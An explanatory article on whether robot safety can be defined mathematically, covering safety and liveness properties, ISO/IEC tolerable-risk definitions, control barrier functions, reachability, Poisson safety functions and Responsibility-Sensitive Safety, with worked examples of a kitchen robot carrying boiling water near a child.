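# Can robot safety be defined mathematically? Formal safety specifications and their critics

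## What it means to define safety for a robot

A safety specification for a robot is an explicit statement, in mathematics, logic or fixed wording, of what the machine must or must not do. Engineers have long written such statements as limits on position, speed and force. Robots are now moving into homes, streets and hospitals, where people, animals and objects turn up in combinations no designer listed beforehand. Some researchers hold that a designer can still write safety as a function, rule or equation, and that a computer can then check whether the robot complies. Critics answer that no written definition covers the situations such a robot will meet.

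A household robot might have to carry a pot of boiling water across a kitchen while a child plays on the floor. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same scene, a robot taking a hot drink past a person or a dog, to trace the steps between wanting safety and achieving it. A designer turns the wish that nobody be scalded into a rule. The robot gathers evidence about the load, the route and the people nearby, and picks an action that the rule permits on that evidence. Whether anyone is scalded then depends on how the water actually moves. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the others go right.

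Defining safety for a robot raises three separate questions: whether anyone can write the danger down as a rule, whether anyone can show that the robot obeys the rule, and whether the rule captures what people mean by safe. For a robot carrying a pot in a kitchen, "keep the pot at least half a metre from the child" is easy to write. The robot might obey it perfectly and still leave the pot on the edge of the counter with its handle sticking out, where the child could later reach it. Engineers who announce a proof have usually answered the second question, while critics who are unimpressed are usually asking the third.

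### State, world model, specification and verification

The state is the list of quantities that describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment. In the kitchen, it might include the robot's position and speed, the tilt of the pot, the height of the water in it, and the position and speed of the child. The designer chooses this list, and a specification can refer only to what is on it. If the designer leaves out the temperature of the water, a pot of boiling water and a pot of cold water are the same state, and no rule defined over that state can treat them differently.

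The half-metre rule is a specification over this state. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), a paper on caregiving robots, gives rules of this kind the form

h(x) = dist(robot, human) − d_min

where x is the state and d_min the smallest permitted distance. States with h(x) ≥ 0 count as safe and states with h(x) < 0 as unsafe. Its authors call such an h a control barrier function.

To predict whether the robot will keep h above zero, an engineer also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the state, such as how far the robot rolls after it brakes, how the water slops and how fast a child can move. Verification means proving or checking that the system meets its specification, given that world model, so the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Suppose the robot needs 0.9 seconds to stop without spilling, and starts to brake when the child is one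 metre away. If the child toddles towards it at half a metre per second, she covers 45 centimetres before it stops, and the rule narrowly holds (ignoring the robot's own motion). If she runs at two metres per second, she covers 1.8 metres and reaches the pot. A proof that assumed toddling would still be correct, but it would not cover a child who runs.

*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of formal methods for robots that work with people, argues that specifications never cover the full behaviour of a physical system and always include assumptions and abstractions, so any guarantee holds only relative to them. This is partly a merit, according to the review, because writing the assumptions out shows the limits of the guarantee. Tsai and colleagues add that a safety check the robot passed a second ago used an observation that may now be out of date.

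### Constraint or objective

A designer can build the half-metre rule into the robot as a constraint, a limit it must respect whatever its other goals, or make closeness to the child part of the objective, the quantity the robot tries to maximise or minimise. Suppose the direct route takes 8 seconds and passes 20 centimetres from the child, and the detour takes 14 seconds and stays a metre away. A robot that minimises seconds plus a penalty of 5 for coming within half a metre scores 13 on the direct route and 14 on the detour, so it carries the boiling water past the child. With a penalty of 7, the direct route scores 15 and the robot takes the detour. Under the constraint, the robot takes the detour however much longer it takes.

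A constraint can also leave the robot with no permitted route, without specifying what it should do instead. If the child sits down in the only doorway, for example, the robot cannot pass through and stay half a metre away. *Embodiment Meets Environment* therefore treats distance to a person as a hard constraint and preferences, such as not blocking someone's view of the television, as soft constraints. The robot should satisfy soft constraints when it can and may relax them when safety or feasibility requires it.

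The choice also affects what happens when the robot's learned behaviour goes wrong. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that training a model with safety among its objectives improves its typical behaviour. But they object that such training does not stop a bad decision, once made, from reaching the motors, so they want separate components that can block an action at the moment of execution.

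### Safety and liveness properties

Computer scientists gave the word "safety" a technical meaning in the 1970s. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, studied programs in which several processes run at once, and divided the properties one might want to prove about them into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. People usually paraphrase these as "something bad never happens" and "something good eventually happens."

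In one of Lamport's examples, a sender and a receiver share a buffer with room for b messages. The safety property is that the number n of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Nobody can examine every possible order of events, so Lamport proves the property using an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout. This requires checking that the condition holds at the start and that every step from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds.

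The same method applies in the kitchen, but the half-metre rule fails the second check, because a robot that is 51 centimetres from the child and moving fast satisfies the rule now and will break it in a moment. The engineer has to find a stronger condition that accounts for speed and braking distance, and prove that instead. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, calls a condition that passes the second check an inductive invariant, and holds that nobody understands why an algorithm is correct without knowing its inductive invariant.

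Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put both notions side by side in exact form. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of executions. Then:

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatever has some continuation that lands in P.

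A violation of a safety property thus happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone. Once the water has landed on the child, nothing the robot does later can make "the water never lands on the child" true. A liveness property cannot fail at any particular moment, because a robot that has not yet delivered the pot may still deliver it.

These definitions concern the form of a requirement, regardless of whether breaking it could injure anyone. Alpern and Schneider list first-come-first-served service among their safety properties, although serving people out of order doesn't physically harm them. Conversely, "the robot eventually turns off the burner" is a liveness property, although most people would call it a safety requirement. Adding a deadline, "within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because if the burner is still on when the ten minutes end, the violation can't be undone.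 The definitions also don't help anyone decide what counts as bad. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that a formal definition of safety is correct, because "bad things" are not a well-defined concept.

### The robot that never moves

Alpern and Schneider also observe that a safety property, unlike a liveness property, cannot require something to happen at some point. A robot that is switched off therefore satisfies many safety properties, such as never spilling water, exceeding a speed limit or driving into a child, but it is useless. The review of human-robot interaction describes the same problem for an automated car merging on a motorway. The safest way to merge is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but that is unreasonable on a busy road.

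The household wants the pot to reach the far counter and nothing to spill before it does. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof takes the smallest safety property that contains the wanted behaviour and pairs it with a liveness property that excludes the unwanted executions the safety property still allows. In the kitchen, these are exactly the executions in which nothing spills and the pot never arrives, including the one in which the robot never moves.

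Standing still is not always safe either. A child can walk up to a parked robot, so the robot cannot guarantee the half-metre rule by itself. A robot already carrying the pot cannot simply freeze, because a sudden stop can spill the water. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment with a fixed robot arm carrying water, in which a stop planned without regard to the liquid took 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. A stop that allowed for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop takes longer, so the robot has to begin it earlier. A robot that abandons the errand halfway also still has to put the boiling water somewhere.

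### Safety as tolerable risk

The committees that write product standards define safety differently. ISO and IEC, the two worldwide federations of national standards bodies, publish a guide for people who draft standards. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". The third, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), changed this to "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Both editions define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm as injury or damage to health, property, or the environment.

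The 2014 edition breaks the probability down further. In the kitchen, it depends on how often the child is within reach of a splash, how often the robot stumbles or drops something, and whether the child could get out of the way. Severity depends on how hot the water is and how much of it there is. If the child is asleep in another room, the risk falls to almost nothing, even though the robot is the same.

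A robot can be safe in either sense without being safe in the other. In Lamport's account, a correctness property is true or false of an individual execution, and a program has the property only if all its executions do. A robot that would scald someone once in a hundred million trips therefore fails "never scalds anyone", although a standards committee might find that risk tolerable. A robot can also keep the half-metre rule on every trip and still pose an intolerable risk, if the pot splashes further than half a metre. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, defines a hazard as a condition that may cause harm and a violation as the failure to meet a stated requirement. By these definitions, a toy on the floor is a hazard even if no rule mentions toys, and a pot at 49 centimetres violates the half-metre rule even if nobody gets hurt.

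A formal safety property does not cover usefulness, so the designer has to add it as a liveness property. ISO/IEC instead include it in their definition of safety. The 1999 guide describes tolerable risk as a balance between the ideal of absolute safety and factors such as benefit to the user, fitness for purpose, cost and the conventions of the society concerned. This makes the definition more humane but much harder to compute, because both editions make tolerable risk depend on "the current values of society", which no formula yields. The 2023 entry for *safety* in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, was written for electrical energy storage and has a note that intolerable risk should be defined "case by case".

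ISO/IEC advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" because the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which no product can be. A parent who asks whether the kitchen robot is safe may well mean it in that absolute sense. The third question, whether the writing captures what people mean, therefore involves at least three possible meanings of "safe", even before anyone writes a rule about the pot.

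### Conditions of use, and what things mean

Each of these claims depends on where the robot works. Engineers of automated vehicles use the term operational design domain for the stated conditions in which a machine is designed to operate. For the kitchen robot, these might be a dry, level floor, good light and loads under three kilograms. ISO/IEC's 2014 guide leaves little room for a manufacturer to exclude running children just to preserve a proof that assumed children toddle. It tells drafters to consider intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes the readily predictable behaviour of children. It also notes that training and protective equipment often control risks in a workplace but may be missing in a home.

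In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) distinguish physical safety from semantic safety. They define physical safety as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its environment, such as collisions, falls, dropped objects and excessive force. Semantic safety is avoiding harm that depends on what things are and mean. Their examples of such harm are serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and leaving a blanket on a space heater, all of which a robot could do with flawless motion. They consider it infeasible to list every such constraint, and extremely hard even to define a state that includes both the physical and the semantic facts of a scene.

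Sinha and colleagues place dangers along a spectrum rather than drawing a sharp line between the two. A danger's position depends on how much context is needed to judge it and how long the harm takes to arrive. The boiling water example covers most of this spectrum. A collision with the child can be judged from distances and speeds, and the harm is immediate. Judging that half a metre is enough for cold water but perhaps not for boiling water requires knowing what is in the pot. A handle left sticking out over the edge of the counter hurts nobody until the child gets up some minutes later and reaches for it. They consider it an open question whether one set of methods can deal with the whole range.

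## Proofs that a robot stays inside a safe region

A robot can obey the half-metre rule and still be moving too fast to avoid breaking it. Control engineers, who design the programs that turn measurements into motor commands, have worked out conditions on the robot's motion that prevent this. Aaron Ames, a control engineer at the California Institute of Technology, pioneered one of them, the control barrier function.

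### The safe set and forward invariance

The function h in the half-metre rule is an example of a safety function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call the states where such a function is zero or more the safe set, with h = 0 on its edge:

C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

A robot 1.4 metres from the person has h = 0.9.

A set C is forward invariant if every motion that starts in C stays in C. Ames and colleagues call a robot safe with respect to C when its controller makes C forward invariant. Lamport could check an invariant step by step, but a robot moves continuously, so engineers check rates of change instead.

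The rates come from the world model, which Ames and colleagues write as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the command, f describes how the state changes when the command is zero, and g describes how the command acts on it. By the chain rule, h then changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)

where ∇h, the gradient of h, lists the slope of h along each state variable. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that C is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point of its edge, provided the gradient is not zero there. In the kitchen, this means that a robot exactly half a metre from the child must not be getting any closer.

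### The control barrier function condition

Nagumo's condition applies only at the edge of the safe set, so it allows a robot to rush at the child and stop abruptly at 50 centimetres. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that controllers that enforce the condition only at the edge are discontinuous and may chatter, meaning the command flips rapidly back and forth. Earlier researchers had instead required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. Under that condition the distance to the child can never shrink, even from five metres to four.

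Ames and his co-authors chose a condition in between:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer picks. (The general version replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again.

The proof that this keeps the robot inside takes two lines. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

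d/dt (e^(αt) h) = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0

So e^(αt) h never decreases, and therefore h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt). If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative.

Suppose the robot's command is its velocity, the child stands still and α is 1 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 0.9 metres per second when h = 0.9, and at up to 0.3 when h = 0.3, slowing further as it gets closer. With α = 4, it could approach at up to 3.6 metres per second when h = 0.9. It could also wait longer before slowing down, but would then have to slow more sharply. The value of α affects how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe region, but not where the edge is.

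A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available command satisfies the condition. Ames and colleagues also give a converse in their 2019 survey. If the safe set is closed and bounded, and some controller can keep the robot inside it, then h satisfies the general version of the condition on that set. An engineer who uses this version therefore doesn't rule out any such set that another method could keep the robot inside.

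The condition also helps if an error pushes the robot outside the safe set. There h is negative, so −αh is positive and the robot has to back away. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, with disturbances present, a relaxed version of the safe set remains forward invariant. In the kitchen, suppose the floor slopes and the robot drifts towards the child 0.1 metres per second faster than its model predicts. Then dh/dt ≥ −αh − 0.1, and with α = 1 the same calculation shows that h never falls below −0.1. The rule now guarantees a distance of only 40 centimetres instead of 50. An engineer who knows the size of the drift can restore the half-metre guarantee by setting the distance in the rule to 0.6 metres.

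### Safety filters

The condition doesn't say where the robot should go. Another program, perhaps a learned one that nobody can inspect, proposes a command u_nom, and a safety filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

This problem minimises a squared distance subject to linear limits, which makes it a quadratic program, and computers solve small quadratic programs very quickly. Ames and colleagues mention controllers of this general type that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on walking robots and scale cars.

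For a robot that takes velocity commands, the filter's output has a short formula, based on a = ∇h · u_nom + αh. If a is zero or more, the proposed command u_nom passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter adds −a∇h/‖∇h‖² to it. For example, suppose the child is straight ahead, with h = 0.9 and α = 1, and the planner commands 2 metres per second forwards and 0.5 to the left. The gradient points away from the child and has length 1, so a = −2 + 0.9 = −1.1. The filter reduces the forward speed by 1.1, to 0.9 metres per second, and leaves the sideways speed at 0.5.

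In the abstract of his talk *Foundations for Safe Autonomy* (MIT LIDS, 2025), Ames presents such filters as wrappers around "black-box, learning-enabled components" that change commands only when needed. They are attractive because the proof does not depend on how the planner works, so it still holds if the planner has learned something wrong.

A filter that keeps a robot safe can also prevent it from finishing its errand. If the planner in the example commands 2 metres per second straight at the child, with no leftward motion, the filter reduces the speed towards zero and the robot ends up facing her, half a metre away, for as long as she stays there. The title of *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) lists "undesired equilibria", "unbounded trajectories" and "limit cycles" (endless loops) among the behaviours of filtered systems. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the filter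 enforces a safety property and leaves liveness to the planner. Ames and colleagues can add the errand to the same quadratic program as a soft constraint, with a slack variable that relaxes it when it conflicts with safety. This gives safety priority but doesn't find a way round the child.

### Braking distance

So far the robot could change its velocity at will. A real robot has mass, and its motors set its acceleration. Suppose it moves at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and must stay 0.5 metres from a person who stands 1.4 metres ahead. Distance alone gives

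h = 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9

which looks comfortable. But a robot with speed v and maximum braking b travels v²/(2b) before it stops, here 4/4 = 1 metre. Subtracting this gives a different function:

h_B = 1.4 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.1

Even if the robot brakes as hard as it can now, it will stop 40 centimetres from the person. It is well inside the safe set according to the first function, but according to the second it has already left the set of states from which it can obey the rule.

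Distance alone does not work as h because the command has no immediate effect on how fast the distance changes. If d is the distance and the command u is the acceleration, the rate of change of h = d − 0.5 is −v, which does not contain u. The filter therefore cannot change that rate at this instant, whatever command it chooses. Ames and colleagues say that most safety constraints on robots have this problem. One of their remedies puts the condition on a higher derivative of h, the first in which u appears.

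Subtracting the stopping distance is another remedy. Ames and colleagues use a function of the same form to keep a car in its lane, with sideways speed squared over twice the maximum sideways acceleration. For the kitchen robot,

h_B = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b)

dh_B/dt = −v − vu/b

Full braking means u = −b, which makes the rate zero. So whenever h_B ≥ 0, at least one command within the brakes' limits satisfies the barrier condition, and h_B is a control barrier function on its safe set.

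With α = 1, a filter that uses h_B acts early. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and is 3.5 metres from the person, it may hold its speed but not increase it. At the same speed, it must brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or more when it is 2 metres away, and it must brake fully at 1.5 metres. At 1.4 metres, the condition requires braking at 2.1 metres per second squared, which is more than the robot can do, so the quadratic program has no solution.

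Ames and colleagues generalise the idea to other evasive manoeuvres, such as a swerve. The engineer picks a manoeuvre, works out what would happen if the robot began it now, and uses the smallest safety margin along the way as the new h, written h_B. Hard braking gives −0.1 in the example, as before, but the value depends on the manoeuvre. If braking harder than 1 metre per second squared would spill the pot, the stopping distance doubles to 2 metres and h_B drops to −1.1, although the positions of the robot and the person are unchanged.

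All of this assumed that the person stands still. The stop lasts 2/2 = 1 second, and someone who walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 metres in that time. The robot then needs

0.5 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.1 metres

before it starts to brake, more than twice the distance it has.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The last calculation assumed one bad case, a steady walk straight at the robot. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set against every disturbance within stated bounds. It treats the situation as a game in which the robot chooses commands to maximize its margin and an opponent chooses the disturbance to minimize it. Here the disturbance is the person's walking speed, which can be anything up to 1.6 metres per second.

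Let l(x) be the plain margin, distance minus 0.5, and let V₀ = l. The computer then works backwards in short time steps:

V_(k+1)(x) = min { l(x), max over u, min over w, of V_k(next state) }

where w is the disturbance and the next state follows from x, u and w. After k steps, V_k(x) is the smallest margin that the robot will see over that stretch of time if it plays as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. As the time steps shrink, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type, which gives the method its name. The safe set is the set of states with V ≥ 0. No larger set is defensible under the same assumptions, because in any state outside it some permitted disturbance defeats every choice of commands.

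For the kitchen robot over one second, the calculation gives V = −1.7 at 1.4 metres and V = 0 at 3.1 metres, matching the arithmetic above. The safe set over an unlimited time is empty for a robot that can brake but not reverse, because the person can always walk up to the robot. To get a useful answer, the engineer has to assume more about people, such as that they stop before they bump into things, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption too.

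V is hard to compute when the state has many variables. The usual computation stores V at every point of a grid over the state space, so with 100 grid points per variable, each additional variable multiplies the work by 100. Distance and speed need 100² = 10,000 values. Six variables need 100⁶, or a trillion, which take up about 8 terabytes at eight bytes each. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so it needs 100¹⁴ values, far more than any computer can handle. Coarser grids and better approximations reduce the work but don't remove the exponential growth.

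Ames and colleagues describe barrier functions as certifying forward invariance while avoiding the "difficult task" of computing the reachable set. The engineer proposes a function h and checks a single inequality. But somebody has to find an h that works, and it may mark out a smaller safe set than necessary. The basic condition also leaves out the opponent; *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) states it explicitly for a system "without disturbance".

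### Solving Poisson's equation on a map of obstacles

For one robot and one person, h can simply be the distance between them minus a constant. A kitchen may also contain a table, four chairs, a dog and an open dishwasher door, all of which can move. The obvious choice for h is then the distance to the nearest obstacle, but the slope of this function changes direction abruptly wherever two obstacles are equally near. A filter that follows the slope can make the robot jerk from side to side there.

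Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, compute h from a picture of the room instead:

1. A camera photographs the scene, and a segmentation program marks which parts of the image are objects.
2. The computer turns this into an occupancy map, a grid of the floor in which every cell is free or occupied, and enlarges the occupied areas to allow for the robot's size.
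3. It sets h = 0 on the outline of every occupied area.
4. It picks a forcing function f that is negative everywhere in the free space.
5. It solves Poisson's equation, ∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² = f, for h in the free space.

The solution behaves like a rubber sheet pinned down along the outlines of the obstacles and pushed up from below everywhere else. The left side of the equation measures how far h at a point is below the average of h around it. Because f is negative, h is above that average, so no free point can be the lowest in its neighbourhood. The lowest value must therefore lie on an outline, where h is zero, so h is positive everywhere else in the free space. Hopf's lemma guarantees that the sheet slopes where it meets an outline, which Nagumo's theorem requires.

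In a corridor 2 metres wide, the Poisson function is smooth where plain distance is not. Let y be the distance from the left wall and set f = −1. Then h = y(2 − y)/2, which is zero at both walls and rises to 0.5 in the middle. The distance to the nearer wall also peaks in the middle, but its slope jumps there from +1 to −1. In simulations by Bahati and colleagues, filters built on a function with this kind of jump in slope made the robot oscillate, and filters built on the Poisson function did not. However, h is not measured in metres. In the middle of a corridor 1 metre wide, h is 0.125, a quarter of its value in the wider corridor, although the distance to the wall is only halved. And since h is zero on the outline, the proof shows only that the robot does not touch anything. To enforce the half-metre rule, the engineer would have to draw the person half a metre larger in every direction.

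The choice of f affects the slopes and smoothness of h. The simplest choice is a negative constant, which the designer can scale to set the average slope along the obstacles. Bahati and colleagues prefer to use a guidance field, made up of arrows that point away from the obstacles. They fix the arrows on the outlines, solve Laplace's equation (Poisson's equation with zero on the right-hand side) to extend them smoothly into the free space, and derive f from how the arrows spread out or converge. A final formula keeps f negative.

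If the robot takes velocity commands, Bahati and colleagues prove that the barrier condition keeps it in the free space forever. If it takes acceleration commands, they shrink the safe set, as the braking example did:

h_B = h − ‖v − k‖²/(2μ)

where v is the robot's velocity, k is a velocity that would satisfy the barrier condition at that spot, and μ is a positive constant. The resemblance to v²/(2b) is only partial. In the braking example b was the limit of the brakes, whereas μ is the designer's choice and the proof places no limit on acceleration. For a robot that can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the engineer still has to show that the filter never asks for more.

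The method is fast because it solves an equation over the two or three dimensions of space, while reachability needs one dimension for every state variable. On a grid of 120 by 120 cells covering 3 by 3 metres, a graphics card solved the equation in 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds. With the camera and segmentation included, Bahati and colleagues updated h about ten times a second, and estimated how fast h was changing by comparing successive solutions. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 16 centimetres, or about six cells, between updates.

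Later papers adapt the construction to other robot shapes. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) solves the equation in three dimensions and evaluates h at sample points along a robot arm, so that both the elbow and the hand must stay clear. *Layered Safety* (2026) lets the safe set depend on which way the robot faces, since a long robot fits through a gap lengthwise but not sideways. *VLPSA* (2026) applies the functions to the actions of learned policies.

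### The risk-aware extension

In the basic method a chair and a child are both just occupied cells. Bahati, Bena and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields*, let the robot treat them differently. They assign each point on an obstacle's surface a flux, the length of the guidance arrow there, and make the arrows longer for riskier obstacles. The filter then uses the guidance field **v** in place of the gradient of h:

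**v** · u ≥ −αh

This is valid because **v** and ∇h both point straight out into the free space on the surface of an obstacle and differ only in length. A command that does not go against **v** therefore does not go against ∇h either, so Nagumo's theorem still applies.

The flux depends on the risk assigned to an obstacle. In one simulation, an image classifier labels the obstacles, and the user gives walls a priority of 1, chairs 3 and humans 6. A formula converts the priorities to risks between 0 and 1, and then converts the risks to fluxes. Other versions base the risk on an obstacle's speed or on the uncertainty about whether a cell is occupied.

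In the corridor, a higher flux makes the filter slow the robot farther from an obstacle. Suppose a person stands at one end of a 2-metre stretch with flux 6 and a wall stands at the other with flux 1. The function h is still y(2 − y)/2, but y is now the distance from the person. In one dimension the guidance field is a straight line, v = 6 − 3.5y. If the robot moves towards the person at 0.5 metres per second and α is 4, the filter starts to slow it at 68 centimetres. If a wall with flux 1 replaced the person, the field would be v = 1 − y and the filter would start to slow the robot at 12 centimetres. At a distance of 10 centimetres, the robot may approach the person at up to about 7 centimetres per second and the wall at up to about 42.

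So the robot slows down earlier and approaches more gently, but the safe set is the same as before. The robot may still approach the person until they almost touch. The user also chooses the numbers 1, 3 and 6, and Bahati and colleagues say the method does not depend on what the risk represents. Every theorem would still hold if a user gave the vase 6 and the dog 1.

### What the proofs assume, and whether anyone can check it

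The proofs rest on different assumptions:

| Method | Sensing | Dynamics | Available commands | What counts as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function and filter | The robot knows its exact state, including the distances in h | f and g are correct; the basic version has no disturbance | Some available command satisfies the condition in every state | Whatever the designer wrote into h |
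| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | The robot knows its exact state | The equations are correct and disturbances stay within stated bounds | The calculation includes the limits | States where the chosen margin l is negative |
| Poisson safety function | The map shows every obstacle surface where it really is | The robot follows velocity or acceleration commands exactly | No upper limit | Occupied cells |
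| Risk-aware extension | As for Poisson, and the labels are right if the risk depends on them | As for Poisson | As for Poisson | Occupied cells, with caution ranked by the user |

Defenders of these methods can reply that stated assumptions can be checked, while a learned planner's assumptions can't be because nobody knows what they are. This is a good reply for three of the four columns, and engineers have started checking those assumptions.

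*Layered Safety* checks the robot's map against overhead video and reports the percentage of occupied cells that the map marks correctly. But the theorem requires the map to mark every occupied cell near the robot, and a high percentage in one room does not show that the map will be complete in another. *Safe-SAGE* (2026), which also combines Poisson functions with labels, acknowledges this limitation, stating that its guarantee holds "up to the limits of perception".

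Engineers can measure how closely a robot follows its commands. Bahati and colleagues measured this in a humanoid that lagged behind its velocity commands and briefly left the safe set, though it hit nothing. Once engineers know the size of the error, they can widen the margin, as with the sloping floor.

The availability of a safe command is the easiest thing to check, at least for simple machines. A quadratic program can have no solution when the safety condition conflicts with the limits of the motors, as happened at 1.4 metres from the person. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that certify in advance that this will not happen within a given region. The tests cover linear systems, whose equations contain no products or powers of the state variables, and mostly safety functions that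 are also linear. Few robots are linear over their whole range of motion.

An engineer can check a map by comparing it with a video, but no measurement shows whether the last column is right to treat occupied cells as the thing to worry about. For the robot that leaves the pot handle sticking out over the counter, h is positive the whole time, so the robot counts as staying inside the safe region.

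## Safety as a rule of conduct, a cost limit or a probability

A kitchen robot that can brake but not reverse cannot guarantee that it will never touch anyone, because a person can always walk up to it. Engineers have responded by redefining safety. Some define it as a rule about the robot's own conduct, which a collision violates only if the robot was at fault. Others accept that harm will sometimes happen and limit its average cost or its probability.

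### Four definitions of obstacle avoidance

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, asked when a ground robot safely avoids obstacles, and concluded that the answer depends on the exact definition of safety. They proved four versions:

- Static safety: the robot never collides with a stationary obstacle.
- Passive safety: the robot never collides with anything while it is moving. If a collision happens, the robot is standing still at the time.
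- Passive friendly safety: the robot also leaves moving obstacles enough room to avoid the collision themselves.
- Passive orientation safety: the robot answers only for part of its surroundings, such as its front and sides. Whatever hits it from behind is to blame.

If v is the robot's speed and d its distance from the nearest obstacle, passive safety requires that at every moment

v = 0 or d > 0

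The robot in the braking example moves at 2 metres per second and needs 1 second and 1 metre to stop. Near a person who walks at up to 1.6 metres per second, it is passively safe if it starts to brake when the person is just over 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 metres away. This holds for an unlimited time, because a stopped robot always satisfies the rule. If the person needs another 1.6 metres to notice the robot and stop walking, passive friendly safety requires the robot to start braking at 4.2 metres.

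Mitsch and colleagues point out that a passively safe robot may stop where nobody can avoid hitting it. A robot carrying a pot of boiling water is still passively safe if it halts in a doorway just in front of a running child. Passive friendly safety would rule this out by requiring the robot to leave her room to stop, provided she can stop within the assumed distance. But a child who is looking over her shoulder may not stop.

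The proofs use a logic for systems in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments and physical motion continues in between. Each theorem has the form

A → [α]P

which means that if A is true at the start, P is true in every state that the program α can reach. Here α is a loop in which the robot picks a command, the obstacle picks any motion within its speed limit, and both then move. A computer program called KeYmaera X checks the proof. The speed limits and braking rates are symbols rather than numbers, so one proof covers every robot and obstacle that fit the equations. Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions with errors in the sensors and motors, as well as liveness theorems that the robot can still reach its waypoints and get through intersections. A robot that never moves would satisfy all four definitions, but not these.

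### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Blame is also the basis of a set of rules for self-driving cars from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car with other cars on every side can do nothing to rule out a collision, and could avoid such positions only by staying parked. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is therefore meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, although it may still be involved in one. RSS formalises the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, starting from five common-sense rules about hitting cars from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents that others would cause.

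The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front brakes hard. For a short response time the car behind does not react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating. Then it brakes until it stops. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

d_min = max { 0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max) }

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max.

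Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared:

1. During the response time the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres.
4. The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

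If the rear car can be relied on to brake at only 3 metres per second squared, step 2 becomes 21²/6 = 73.5 metres and the gap grows to about 59 metres.

When the gap falls below d_min, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the one in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. They give similar definitions for sideways motion, and prove that if all cars on a multi-lane road respond properly, none collide.

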